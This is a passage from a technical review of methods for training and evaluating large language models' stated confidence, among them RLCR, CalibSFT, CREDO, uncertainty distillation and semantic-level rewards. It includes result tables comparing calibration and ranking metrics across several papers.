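| RLCR | Written number | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was almost the same with RLCR (62.1%) as without it (63.0%). RLCR had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on both HotpotQA and the other datasets, though its ECE on the other datasets was still 0.21. RLCR ranked answers best only on the other datasets, because on HotpotQA the plain token probabilities of the model trained without RLCR did slightly better. On maths problems, a separate training run reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10.

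The HotpotQA training questions also made part of the calibration reward easy to earn. Each question came with eight paragraphs. Damani and colleagues had removed both of the paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the questions, one in another third and none in the rest. A model could therefore lower its confidence when evidence was missing, without assessing its own answer.

### What a proper scoring rule guarantees

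Under a proper scoring rule, the best confidence to report is the probability of being correct given the information used, but the rule does not determine what that information is. Damani and colleagues point out that once a model has written an answer, the answer is either right or wrong, so its objective probability of being correct is 1 or 0. Any value in between reflects the limits of what the model knows or can compute. The ConfTuner proof uses the probability of being correct given the question alone, although the model writes its confidence after the answer and could also use the answer.

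Suppose a model attempts the same question ten times. It answers A, which is right, seven times and B three times. If it judges its chance of being right from the question alone, it should state a confidence of 0.7 on every attempt. If it can fully judge the answer, it should state 1 for A and 0 for B. Now suppose it can only check its answers roughly, and six of the seven right attempts and one of the three wrong ones pass the check. It should then state 6/7, or about 0.86, for attempts that pass and 1/3 for those that fail.

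| Information used | Report on right attempts | Report on wrong attempts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Average RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Question and rough check | 0.86 (six), 0.33 (one) | 0.86 (one), 0.33 (two) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Full judgement of the answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

All three reports are calibrated, but the question-only report cannot separate the right attempts from the wrong ones. The reward favours better-informed reports, so it encourages a model to judge its answers if it can. If it can't, reporting 0.7 every time is the best it can do, and more training with the same reward won't make the attempts distinguishable. A low ECE after training is compatible with any row of the table, so we need separate evidence about what a trained model's reports track to tell which row describes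 it.

### Mixing the question's success rate with the outcome

RLCR can learn only from confidence values that the model writes during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (September 2026) showed how much this restricts it in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, by sampling ten responses per maths question from three reasoning models that had not had confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers had the same few high values as right ones.

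The mathematics of the training update explains why such a habit persists. If the model writes confidence value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the expected push on that value's raw score is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for writing the value and $J$ is the average over all values. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes "0.95" 98% of the time and "0.30" 2% of the time. The push towards "0.30" is only 0.008. If the model wrote the two values equally often, it would be 0.106, about 13 times as large.

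Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage of supervised fine-tuning, called CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each question from Qwen3-8B and computed the share that were right, $s_x$. The target for response $i$, with grade $y_i$, combines this success rate with the response's own outcome:

$$c_i = \lambda s_x + (1 - \lambda) y_i.$$

Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5. In the 7-of-10 example, the target is 0.85 for A and 0.35 for B. The average over the ten attempts is still 0.7, and they prove that mixing leaves the best question-level report unchanged. But mixing changes the best report for a model that can judge individual answers. Such a model should report 1 for A, but the target moves its report towards the question's success rate. They accept this bias because mixing reduces the variance of the target by about 73%.

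The weight $\lambda$ also determines whether the target can rank a wrong answer above a right one. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the target is 0.55 for a right answer to a question with a 10% success rate and 0.45 for a wrong answer to a question with a 90% success rate. With $\lambda = 0.75$, the targets are 0.33 and 0.68, so the wrong answer to the easier question gets the higher confidence.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same 5,400 responses with each of five weights, without reinforcement learning afterwards. The model wrote its confidence as text. The scores are averages over eight maths benchmarks and eight other reasoning and factual benchmarks.

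| Target | Maths AUROC | Maths Brier | Other AUROC | Other Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.681 | 0.325 | 0.592 | 0.389 |
| $\lambda = 0.25$ | 0.780 | 0.188 | 0.669 | 0.299 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.797 | 0.177 | 0.678 | 0.308 |
| $\lambda = 0.75$ | 0.759 | 0.200 | 0.658 | 0.284 |
| Question only ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.733 | 0.199 | 0.572 | 0.357 |

The outcome-only target did worst on three of the four measures, although a grade is a good target under a proper scoring rule. This is probably because this stage used the ordinary token-by-token loss, which treats "0.00" and "1.00" as text to imitate. The model then learns to choose between the two at random instead of stating a probability between them, which the tokenized Brier score avoids. The proof about the mixed target assumes a loss that scores the number, so it does not strictly cover this stage. The question-only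 target produced a maths AUROC of 0.733 even though it gave right and wrong attempts at a question identical values, so knowing which questions are hard was enough for fairly good ranking.

The full method also balances the training data. The model answers many of the questions right every time or wrong every time, so 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. To balance them, Wang and colleagues drew 349 responses for each of 100 target values. With $\lambda = 0.5$, right answers have targets above 0.5 and wrong answers have targets below it, so exactly half the balanced examples are right. This may explain why the fine-tuned model became badly underconfident on easy problems. On GSM8K it was right 94.6% of the time, but its ECE rose from 0.034 before training to 0.306.

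Reinforcement learning then removed most of that error. Starting RLCR from the fine-tuned model instead of the original reduced ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on the maths benchmarks and from 0.312 to 0.182 on the others. AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863 on maths but only from 0.694 to 0.713 on the others. Starting from the fine-tuned model also improved average AUROC and ECE for the four other reinforcement learning methods tested. Fine-tuning alone had reduced AUROC outside maths from 0.657 to 0.612, so the model needed both stages.

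These gains let a developer use more of the model's answers. Wang and colleagues chose confidence thresholds that guaranteed, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 10% among accepted maths answers. At those thresholds, RLCR could answer 31.4% of the questions alone and 62.6% with the extra stage. A perfect ranking would have allowed 82.0%. But the extra stage takes a lot of computation the first time. Sampling the 50 responses per question took about 147 GPU-hours, more than the 127 that Wang and colleagues estimate for 200 steps of RLCR. They did not give plain RLCR the same extra computation in the comparison.

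During training from the original model, ECE fell, but so did AUROC, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68 across three methods. This is hard to reconcile with RLCR's final AUROC on the maths benchmarks, which was well above the original model's 0.719. The training batches may explain the difference, because they kept only questions with both right and wrong responses. If the AUROC curves come from those batches, they leave out the questions that the model always or never solves, where recognising difficulty helps ranking most.

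### Confidence without a written number

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues), another September 2026 paper, identified two problems with having a model sample its confidence as text. The first is random variation. If the right report is 0.8 and the model writes "0.6" or "1.0" with equal probability, its average is correct, but its expected squared error is 0.04 higher than if it always wrote "0.8". The model can avoid this variation by always writing the same number in the same situation. The second problem is that in practice models use only a few numbers, so right and wrong answers end up sharing them.

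The other drawback is that a sampled number has no useful derivative with respect to the model's parameters, so reinforcement learning can only use the reward each number received. ConfTuner avoids this by summing over all possible confidence tokens, but its output is still a written number.

Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence ($H$) and one for low ($L$). After the model has answered and written an analysis of its uncertainty, CREDO computes its confidence from the raw scores of the two tokens:

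$$c = \frac{e^{z_H}}{e^{z_H} + e^{z_L}}.$$

The output, $c$, is a continuous number that the model never writes. Training adjusts it directly by minimising its squared distance from the average of the answer's grade and the success rate among eight attempts at the question. CREDO also uses $c$ when training the model to answer, giving more weight to wrong answers with high confidence and correct answers with low confidence.

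The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on maths from one training run of each kind. In the rows marked "digit average", Fan and colleagues averaged the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, instead of using the number it wrote.

| Training | Confidence readout | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Written number | 0.717 | 0.174 | 0.820 |
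| Correctness only | Digit average | 0.717 | 0.170 | 0.886 |
| Correctness only | Separately trained probe | 0.702 | 0.106 | 0.902 |
| RLCR | Written number | 0.682 | 0.167 | 0.837 |
| RLCR | Digit average | 0.682 | 0.164 | 0.855 |
| CREDO | Two reserved tokens | 0.753 | 0.094 | 0.933 |
| CREDO, adapted to digits | Digit average | 0.676 | 0.251 | 0.671 |

Writing the number loses information. Replacing it with the digit average raised the correctness-only model's AUROC from 0.820 to 0.886, with no further training. With the digit average, RLCR had no advantage in ranking. Its AUROC averaged 0.852 over three runs, compared with 0.864 for the correctness-only model. The gap is too small to show that RLCR made ranking worse, but the result suggests that the model's digit probabilities already contained much of the information that separates right answers from wrong ones.

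CREDO did best on all three measures, but its readout accounts for only part of the lead. A probe attached to the correctness-only model had an AUROC of 0.902. When Fan and colleagues removed the extra weight on surprising outcomes, CREDO's AUROC fell to 0.904. These models also give different answers, so each AUROC comes from ranking a different set of right and wrong responses.

The last row does not fit well with the explanation based on two costs. The digit average is continuous and training could adjust it directly, yet this version ranked answers worse than an RLCR model whose digit average was never trained. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a weaker training signal from the digits. The result comes from a single run, but a run on coding problems showed the same weakness, with an AUROC of 0.724 against CREDO's 0.869.

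A continuous readout also gives developers finer control over when to accept an answer. On maths, CREDO had 372 usable thresholds, compared with 15 for RLCR's written numbers. But because half of CREDO's target is the question's success rate, its confidence still partly reflects the question's difficulty. In the 7-of-10 example, a readout that could perfectly distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones would learn to report about 0.87 for A and 0.31 for B.

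## Training stated confidence on the model's own sampled answers

Developers sample many answers from the model to each training question, measure how often each one comes up, and fine-tune the model to give its answer with that frequency, or a number derived from it, as its stated confidence. This is a form of distillation, which means training a model to reproduce in a single step the result of a procedure that takes more compute. Here that procedure is repeated sampling, which users no longer need to do.

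### From sampled answers to a training target

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, do this in three steps. First, they sample 100 answers to each training question, group matching answers and compute how often each answer appears, so rare answers start with lower confidence targets than common ones. The main tests used multiple-choice questions, which made the grouping easy.

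The second step calibrates the frequencies against graded answers. Hager and colleagues use isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve $c$ to the observed accuracy at each frequency. If answers with a frequency of 0.9 are right 70% of the time, then $c(0.9) = 0.7$. The questions should be held out of the model's earlier training. A model is more accurate on questions it has memorised, so a curve fitted to them would overestimate accuracy on new ones.

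In the third step, they divide the calibrated probabilities into five equal ranges, labeled from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". They add the matching phrase to each sampled answer and fine-tune the model on the result. The trained model writes an answer and its confidence phrase in one pass.

The training data can include wrong answers with low-confidence phrases as well as right answers with high-confidence ones. Including wrong answers gives the model more examples of low confidence, but training on them also teaches the model to answer wrongly. Hager and colleagues tested this on Instruct-T5, a small model they built for the purpose. Allowing up to three wrong answers per question instead of none raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 but cut accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7%. In their experiments with larger models, they allowed at most one wrong answer per question.

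Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to write a number instead of a phrase. They sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 1 and took the share $s$ that matched the most common answer. The target was

$$\hat{c} = a(s) + \varepsilon,$$

where $a(s)$ is the accuracy on all questions in the dataset with that share, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise between −0.05 and 0.05. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from many academic fields, a share of 0.8 might correspond to an accuracy of only 0.35, so the target would be about 0.35. The noise discourages the model from repeating a few fixed numbers. On TriviaQA, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 81 distinct confidence values after training with noise and 12 after training without it, but the noise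 had no measurable effect on AUROC or ECE.

Each training example pairs this number with the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. The fine-tuning therefore does not teach the model new facts, and GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy barely changed.

### How close the trained report comes to sampling

Hager and colleagues tested two instruction-tuned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and SocialIQA, which asks about social situations. They compared the trained phrases with semantic clustering, a score based on Farquhar and colleagues' work and computed from 20 samples per question. The table gives AUROC.

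| Model and benchmark | Prompted phrase | Trained phrase | Semantic clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.693 | 0.667 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.743 | 0.646 |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.632 | 0.603 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.601 |

The trained models surprisingly beat the sampling they were trained to imitate, but the comparison favours them in several ways. Hager and colleagues sorted the semantic clustering scores into five bins to match the five phrases, which discards some of the ranking information. The trained models also learned from 100 samples per question and from grades on 20,000 questions, while the clustering score used 20 samples and no grades. Training also changed the models' answers, so the two AUROCs were computed on different sets of answers. A fairer test would compare the phrases with calibrated frequencies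 from 100 samples.

The trained phrases were also useful for selecting answers. On SocialIQA, 83.3% of the answers that Llama marked with high or very high confidence were right, compared with 75.8% of those selected by semantic clustering. With Ministral on MMLU, semantic clustering did better, with 82.1% right compared with 76.6% for the trained phrases.

This method saves compute at inference but requires a lot of it for training. Sampling answers for SocialIQA took 350 hours on A100 GPUs, while fine-tuning Llama took three hours on two A100s.

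Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately for each dataset, using 2,000 training questions for MMLU-Pro, 2,000 for GSM8K and 800 for TriviaQA. Their results allow a closer comparison with the agreement score that supplied the targets, which comes from ten samples of the original model.

| Model and benchmark | AUROC, stated before training | AUROC, stated after training | AUROC, agreement | ECE, stated after training | ECE, agreement |
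|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU-Pro | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

In five of the six cases, the trained number ranked answers worse than agreement did, by 0.03 to 0.07. A single output therefore recovered most, but not all, of the ranking that ten samples provide. The trained number had a lower ECE in five cases, but this is weak evidence that it is the better signal, because a developer with the same graded questions could apply the curve $a(s)$ to agreement directly.

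The comparison is still not exact. Agreement measures confidence in the most common of ten answers, while the trained number measures confidence in the single answer that the fine-tuned model gives. For GPT-4.1-mini on TriviaQA, the most common answer was right 56% of the time and the single answer 50%. Steyvers and colleagues also left out many questions on which all ten samples agreed, to keep them from dominating the data. On the full sets, GPT-4.1-mini's agreement had somewhat higher AUROCs of 0.75, 0.86 and 0.81. The models also had to answer the maths problems with only an integer, which probably explains why even the most common answer was right only 46% of the time on the full GSM8K set.

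### What the calibration step contributes

Both groups tried training without the calibration step. For GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K, Steyvers and colleagues found that adding calibration lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.04 but changed AUROC only from 0.79 to 0.76. The other datasets showed the same pattern. This is expected, because calibration is only a rescaling and keeps the answers in the same order as long as accuracy rises with agreement.

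Hager and colleagues, by contrast, found that AUROC for Llama on SocialIQA was higher with calibration (0.784) than without it (0.680). This is probably because they convert the numbers to five phrases afterwards. If most of the raw frequencies are above 0.8, most answers get "very high confidence" and the model has little to learn from. Calibration spreads the answers over more phrases. For Instruct-T5, whose raw frequencies were already well calibrated, AUROC was 0.751 with or without calibration.

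Another experiment used calibration questions that FLAN-T5, another small model, had already seen in training. The confidence phrases it was trained to produce had an AUROC of 0.873, slightly below the 0.892 from its calibrated token probabilities. Omitting the calibration step raised the phrases' AUROC to 0.883. For Instruct-T5, which had not seen the questions, the phrases had an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.667 for token probabilities. Developers often do not know what is in a model's pretraining data, so it is difficult to check whether the model has seen the calibration questions.

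Steyvers and colleagues note that some researchers deliberately omit the calibration step. These researchers want the stated confidence to be faithful to how much the model's own answers vary. A model that always answers "Sydney" would be faithful in this sense if it stated full confidence, even though the answer is wrong.

### New domains and a different confidence task

To test whether the training carried over to other kinds of questions, Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on all three datasets together and tested it on three others. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 on TruthfulQA, from 0.71 to 0.75 on the medical benchmark MetaMedQA and from 0.58 to 0.63 on the legal benchmark LegalBench. These gains were smaller than the average gain of 0.17 on the training domains. ECE fell on the medical and legal questions but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA. Llama's ECE on TruthfulQA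 also rose, from 0.08 to 0.18.

Training on a single dataset transferred less reliably. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 21% to 6% after fine-tuning on TriviaQA alone, and its AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.75 to 0.71 after fine-tuning on GSM8K alone.

Steyvers and colleagues also used a second confidence task, in which the model sees two questions and chooses the one it is more likely to answer correctly. The training target was the question whose sampled answers agreed more. Training on either task did not help with the other, as it should have if the model had learned a general sense of its own uncertainty. On the three new benchmarks, GPT-4.1-mini trained only on comparisons had an average AUROC 0.02 lower when it stated a number, and training only on numbers did not improve its comparisons.

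Training on both tasks together raised the AUROC of stated confidence on the new benchmarks by a further 0.03 for both models, but it left Llama slightly worse at comparisons than training on comparisons alone. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the two tasks are separate skills, and that joint training makes them only partly shared. The greater variety of training examples may also explain part of the gain from joint training.

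### Hedging words trained on semantic uncertainty

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use words such as "probably" and "might", because people rarely attach percentages to their answers. To score these hedges, they built a small classifier that converts a sentence to a confidence between 0 and 100. Its scores typically differed from average human ratings by about seven points. But they had first discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for each level of confidence, so the remaining ratings agree more closely than readers normally would. They acknowledge that readers could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean either 30% or 70%.

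To build the training data, Tao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and used the model's semantic uncertainty to assign one of five confidence levels. They then gave four commercial models, including GPT-5, the correct answers and prompted them to write target sentences for each level, expressing the answer with different amounts of confidence or declining to answer at the lowest level. This produced 8,000 training pairs.

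The hedge therefore reflects how much Qwen's answers varied, while the answer next to it is the benchmark's correct one. If Qwen answered "Sydney" ten times out of ten to the question about Australia's capital, its semantic uncertainty would be zero and the training sentence would confidently name Canberra. The training data would then contain no example of doubt for a question the model consistently gets wrong. The method is also question-level, because the hedge is equally strong whichever answer the model would have given.

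The table compares the trained hedges with other signals from the untrained model. AUROC counts a refusal to answer as zero confidence, and ECE leaves refusals out.

| Signal | SimpleQA AUROC | SimpleQA ECE | NQ-Open AUROC | NQ-Open ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges, no request to hedge | 0.479 | 0.778 | 0.501 | 0.440 |
| Hedges, prompted | 0.663 | 0.715 | 0.565 | 0.407 |
| Written number, prompted | 0.634 | 0.807 | 0.569 | 0.659 |
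| Semantic uncertainty | 0.749 | 0.486 | 0.725 | 0.388 |
| Hedges after training | 0.577 | 0.755 | 0.733 | 0.284 |

On NQ-Open, a set of search questions, the trained hedges outperformed semantic uncertainty slightly in AUROC and by more in ECE. On SimpleQA they did far worse, and even prompting the untrained model to hedge gave a better ranking. This is odd because the training questions came from SimpleQA, although there were only 200 of them, which is very few for learning when answers are likely to vary. Tao and colleagues describe the method as a consistent improvement, but it consistently improved only on the model's default hedging, not on the sampling score that supplied the training targets.

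### Counting correct samples instead of matching ones

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested a similar idea on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and preregistered the method and success criterion. Before training, the model wrote near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The AUROC of these confidence percentages was 0.554.

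For training, Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other TriviaQA questions at a temperature of 0.7. The number of correct answers determined the target confidence, which ranged from 5% when none were correct to 95% when all ten were. The registered plan included a filter that kept only questions on which the most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. All ten samples were correct for 963 of the 1,107 remaining questions, so at least 87% of the training examples had the same target of 95%, and the model had almost no examples of low confidence.

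The registered experiment failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which raised AUROC to 0.774, and labelled this result exploratory. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501, so learning the output format cannot explain the gain.

Almost all the new reports were either 5% or 95%. Of the 494 answers given 5%, 22.3% were right, and of the 498 given 95%, 77.1% were right. The reports separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but 5% was about 17 percentage points too low and 95% about 18 too high. The reports were nearly all at these two values because of the training data, in which the model had answered 85% of the questions correctly either every time or never. When Cacioli grouped the test questions by difficulty for the model,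 the reports did not rank answers reliably better within the groups.

Accuracy on TriviaQA fell to 49.7%, 7.5 points below the original model. Wrong answers in the training data can't fully explain the drop, because the model trained on filtered data, which had no wrong answers, lost almost the same amount. On MMLU, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4% and AUROC from 0.535 to 0.616. Training on trivia probably didn't teach the model that much about other subjects. The format of its answers also changed, which required a different parser, and Cacioli considers this a possible cause.

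Cacioli calls the count of correct samples "self-consistency", but this target is the model's success rate on the question, as in the correctness-based methods, rather than the agreement among its answers. If all ten samples name Sydney as Australia's capital, agreement is 1 and Cacioli's count is 0. The count requires the answer key, so it can't be used as a confidence score on a new question. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the count on the test questions, which shows only that a model that gets a question right in ten samples usually gets it right in the next.

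This also affects what the rerun shows about distillation. Cacioli divides the trained report's AUROC of 0.774 by the original signal's 0.999 and estimates that the report retains about 77.5% of the signal's discrimination. But an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the report retains about 55% of the above-chance discrimination. A linear probe on the original model's activations had a higher AUROC than the trained report, 0.837, but was tested on a different set of answers.

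The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, who used one small model and one training run for each condition. Cacioli reports an improvement of 0.168 in the rerun (95% confidence interval 0.132 to 0.203), which is hard to reconcile with the difference of 0.220 between the two AUROCs.

### What a copy of agreement can add

Suppose a model learns to report its sampling agreement perfectly. Let $A$ be the agreement, $R$ the stated confidence and $Y$ the correctness of the answer. If $R$ depends only on $A$, then

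$$P(Y = 1 \mid A, R) = P(Y = 1 \mid A).$$

A developer who already has the agreement score learns nothing more about correctness from the model's stated confidence. Its only advantage is that it takes less compute than repeated sampling. Both measures are unreliable when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

A trained confidence report can still rank answers better than the sample agreement it was trained on, because that agreement is a noisy measurement. If a model gives its most likely answer with probability $p$, the share of $K$ samples containing that answer has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, which is 0.14 for $p = 0.7$ and ten samples. Fine-tuning averages out some of this noise over many similar questions, so the report may be closer to 0.7 than the share in any one batch of ten. This only makes the report a better estimate of agreement, and a developer could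 get the same improvement by drawing more samples.

How the developer uses the grades determines whether a target contains any information beyond how much the samples agree. The table shows an invented set of 100 questions. In the last column, the target is the share of samples that are correct, as in Cacioli's experiment.

| Questions | Raw agreement | Calibrated agreement | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
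| 60 answered right every time | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 20 with the same wrong answer every time | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 10 where six of ten samples agree on the right answer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 where six of ten agree on a wrong answer and two are right | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| AUROC for the most common answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.22 | 0 | 0.06 |

Calibration uses the grades to correct the overall level of confidence, but it gives the 20 consistent errors the same target as the 60 consistent successes. Calibration can still improve ranking when the data come from several sources. Steyvers and colleagues fit a separate curve to each dataset, so the same level of agreement can produce a lower target on MMLU-Pro than on TriviaQA. A model trained on both can learn which kinds of question make its agreement misleading, which it couldn't learn from agreement alone.

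The share of correct samples separates questions the model consistently gets wrong from those it consistently gets right, so this target contains outside information about both. The model's stated confidence after training may carry only part of this information. On a new question the model has no answer key, and it can lower its confidence only if something about the question or its answer resembles the errors it saw in training.

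In Steyvers and colleagues' comparison task, a model can get better at choosing the question with higher agreement among its sampled answers without getting better at choosing the one it answered correctly. After training on GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini chose the question with higher agreement in 75% of pairs, up from 61%. But when it answered only one of the two questions correctly, it chose that question 74% of the time, compared with 75% before training. On MMLU-Pro, both measures improved, with agreement rising from 57% to 72% and correctness from 55% to 64%.

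### Training the answers instead of the report

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* uses reference answers to train a model so that agreement among its sampled answers is a better guide to correctness, rather than training its stated confidence to match that agreement. One motivation is that a Llama model trained with RLCR stated different confidence levels for responses with the same meaning.

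During reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers to each question. For answer $j$, let $Q_j$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\hat{p}_j$ be the share of the other seven answers that agree with it. The total reward is

$$r_j = Q_j + \lambda\left[Q_j\,\hat{p}_j + (1 - Q_j)(1 - \hat{p}_j)\right].$$

The bracketed term rewards right answers for agreeing with the other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. Suppose four answers are "Canberra", which is right, three are "Sydney" and one is "Melbourne". The bracketed term is 0.43 for each Canberra answer, 0.71 for each Sydney answer and 1 for Melbourne, so on its own it would give the lone wrong answer the highest reward. With $\lambda = 1$, the total rewards are 1.43, 0.71 and 1, and the right answer gets the most. The weight $\lambda$ starts low and grows during training, as right answers become more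 common.

After training, the confidence score is $e^{-\mathrm{SE}}$, which is 1 when all the sampled answers agree and falls as they spread out. Each cell in the next table shows AUROC followed by ECE, averaged over HotpotQA, which supplied the training questions, and three other question-answering datasets. Rewarding Doubt is another reinforcement learning method that trains a model to write its confidence.

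| Training | Confidence readout | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Semantic entropy | 0.747 / 0.173 | 0.788 / 0.259 | 0.743 / 0.201 |
| RLCR | Written confidence | 0.702 / 0.163 | 0.703 / 0.199 | 0.675 / 0.184 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Written confidence | 0.777 / 0.197 | 0.760 / 0.122 | 0.802 / 0.133 |
| Semantic-level reward | Semantic entropy | 0.834 / 0.108 | 0.868 / 0.111 | 0.805 / 0.130 |

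The semantic-level reward gave the best averages for all three models, though its lead over Rewarding Doubt on Mistral was tiny. Models trained with it were somewhat less accurate than models trained for correctness alone. On HotpotQA, Llama answered 27.0% of questions correctly with the semantic-level reward and 30.8% with the correctness reward, up from 18.8% before either kind of training. Users also have to sample several answers to get the confidence score, while the two written-confidence methods need only one.

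This training makes agreement among the sampled answers partly reflect the answer key, but it has difficulty correcting errors that appear in every sample. The learning algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question. If all eight answers are "Sydney", they all get zero reward, and the comparison provides no signal for changing the model. If one of the eight is the correct answer, "Melbourne", it gets a higher reward than the others, and training starts to reduce the agreement on Sydney.

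## Which signal better separates right answers from wrong ones

When a model is only prompted for a confidence number, agreement among its sampled answers usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than that number does. The gap narrows when the model reasons at length before stating its confidence. Results for models trained on correctness are few and mixed. The signal that better separates right from wrong answers is not always the better calibrated one.

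### Models prompted for confidence

The largest of these comparisons is *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), which covers 685,000 long answers from twelve open models. It uses 250 questions from each of eight datasets. Five are multiple-choice, ranging from grade-school science exams to GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and three consist of calculation problems. Each model answered each prompt ten times, reasoning step by step, and a follow-up prompt asked for the probability that the answer was right. The paper uses the term "answer frequency" for the sampling consistency of the answer being judged.

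Müller and colleagues tested the models as released, without training them to state confidence. In their calibration plots, answer frequency tracked accuracy closely on both kinds of question. Stated confidence clustered on a few high values, and in the instruction-tuned models it had no meaningful relation to accuracy. P(True) did no better, and in several models it was close to 1 for nearly every answer.

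In the multiple-choice part of this test, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect, rather than pick one, to avoid a bias towards particular option letters. Agreement there means agreement on a yes-or-no verdict. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that rejected every option would give the same verdict every time and be right on 75% of its verdicts.

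They left out semantic entropy because they regarded it as a method for individual claims and too computationally demanding for long answers. That objection applies to the version that splits a long text into claims. For yes-or-no verdicts, entropy depends only on the share of samples that give the majority answer, so it would have ranked the questions in the same order as agreement.

Hobelsberger and colleagues tested one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with five samples per question at a temperature of 0.7. On TriviaQA, consistency had an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.700 for a single stated confidence, and consistency's ECE was less than half that of stated confidence. On SQuAD, consistency's lead in AUROC was larger.

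They did not report consistency for the maths set GSM8K, but another of their scores comes close to it. They asked for an answer and a confidence $C_i$ five times, then computed the share of the total stated confidence that went to answers matching the majority answer $\tilde{Y}$:

$$\hat{C} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[Y_i = \tilde{Y}]\, C_i}{\sum_i C_i}.$$

If the model states the same confidence every time, the confidence-weighted score equals the share of samples that give the most common answer. On GSM8K, single stated confidences averaged close to 100%, so they had little room to vary. The AUROC was 0.548 for one stated confidence and 0.736 for the weighted score, which suggests that most of the gain came from agreement among samples. The weighted score did not help on TriviaQA, where its AUROC was 0.690. This may be partly because free-text answers are harder to match than final numbers.

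The ECE of 0.145 reported for the weighted score on GSM8K has the same fault as the SQuAD figure discussed earlier. Accuracy was 78.1% and the average score was 47.0%, so the ECE must be at least 0.311. The AUROCs are safer to rely on for this study.

A score based on the probability of the answer's tokens beat both signals in Hobelsberger and colleagues' tests, with AUROCs of 0.836 on SQuAD, 0.841 on TriviaQA and 0.838 on GSM8K. Like a stated confidence, it requires only one output. The weak results for prompted confidence therefore show that the number the model writes omits much of the information about correctness that one output contains.

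Medical questions have produced a similar ordering. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) describes an earlier clinical study in which agreement among samples beat the alternatives on both discrimination and calibration, though its calibration was imperfect. That study covered only diagnosis and treatment questions and used models that are now old. Testoni and Calixto extended the comparison to 1,810 exam questions from eleven specialties and ten open models, including two reasoning models and two trained on medical text.

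Testoni and Calixto had each model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked for a certainty score. For semantic entropy, they sampled ten answers and grouped them by the option chosen. They shuffled the options before every sample, so a model that tended to pick the first option regardless of its content would give scattered answers and get a high entropy.

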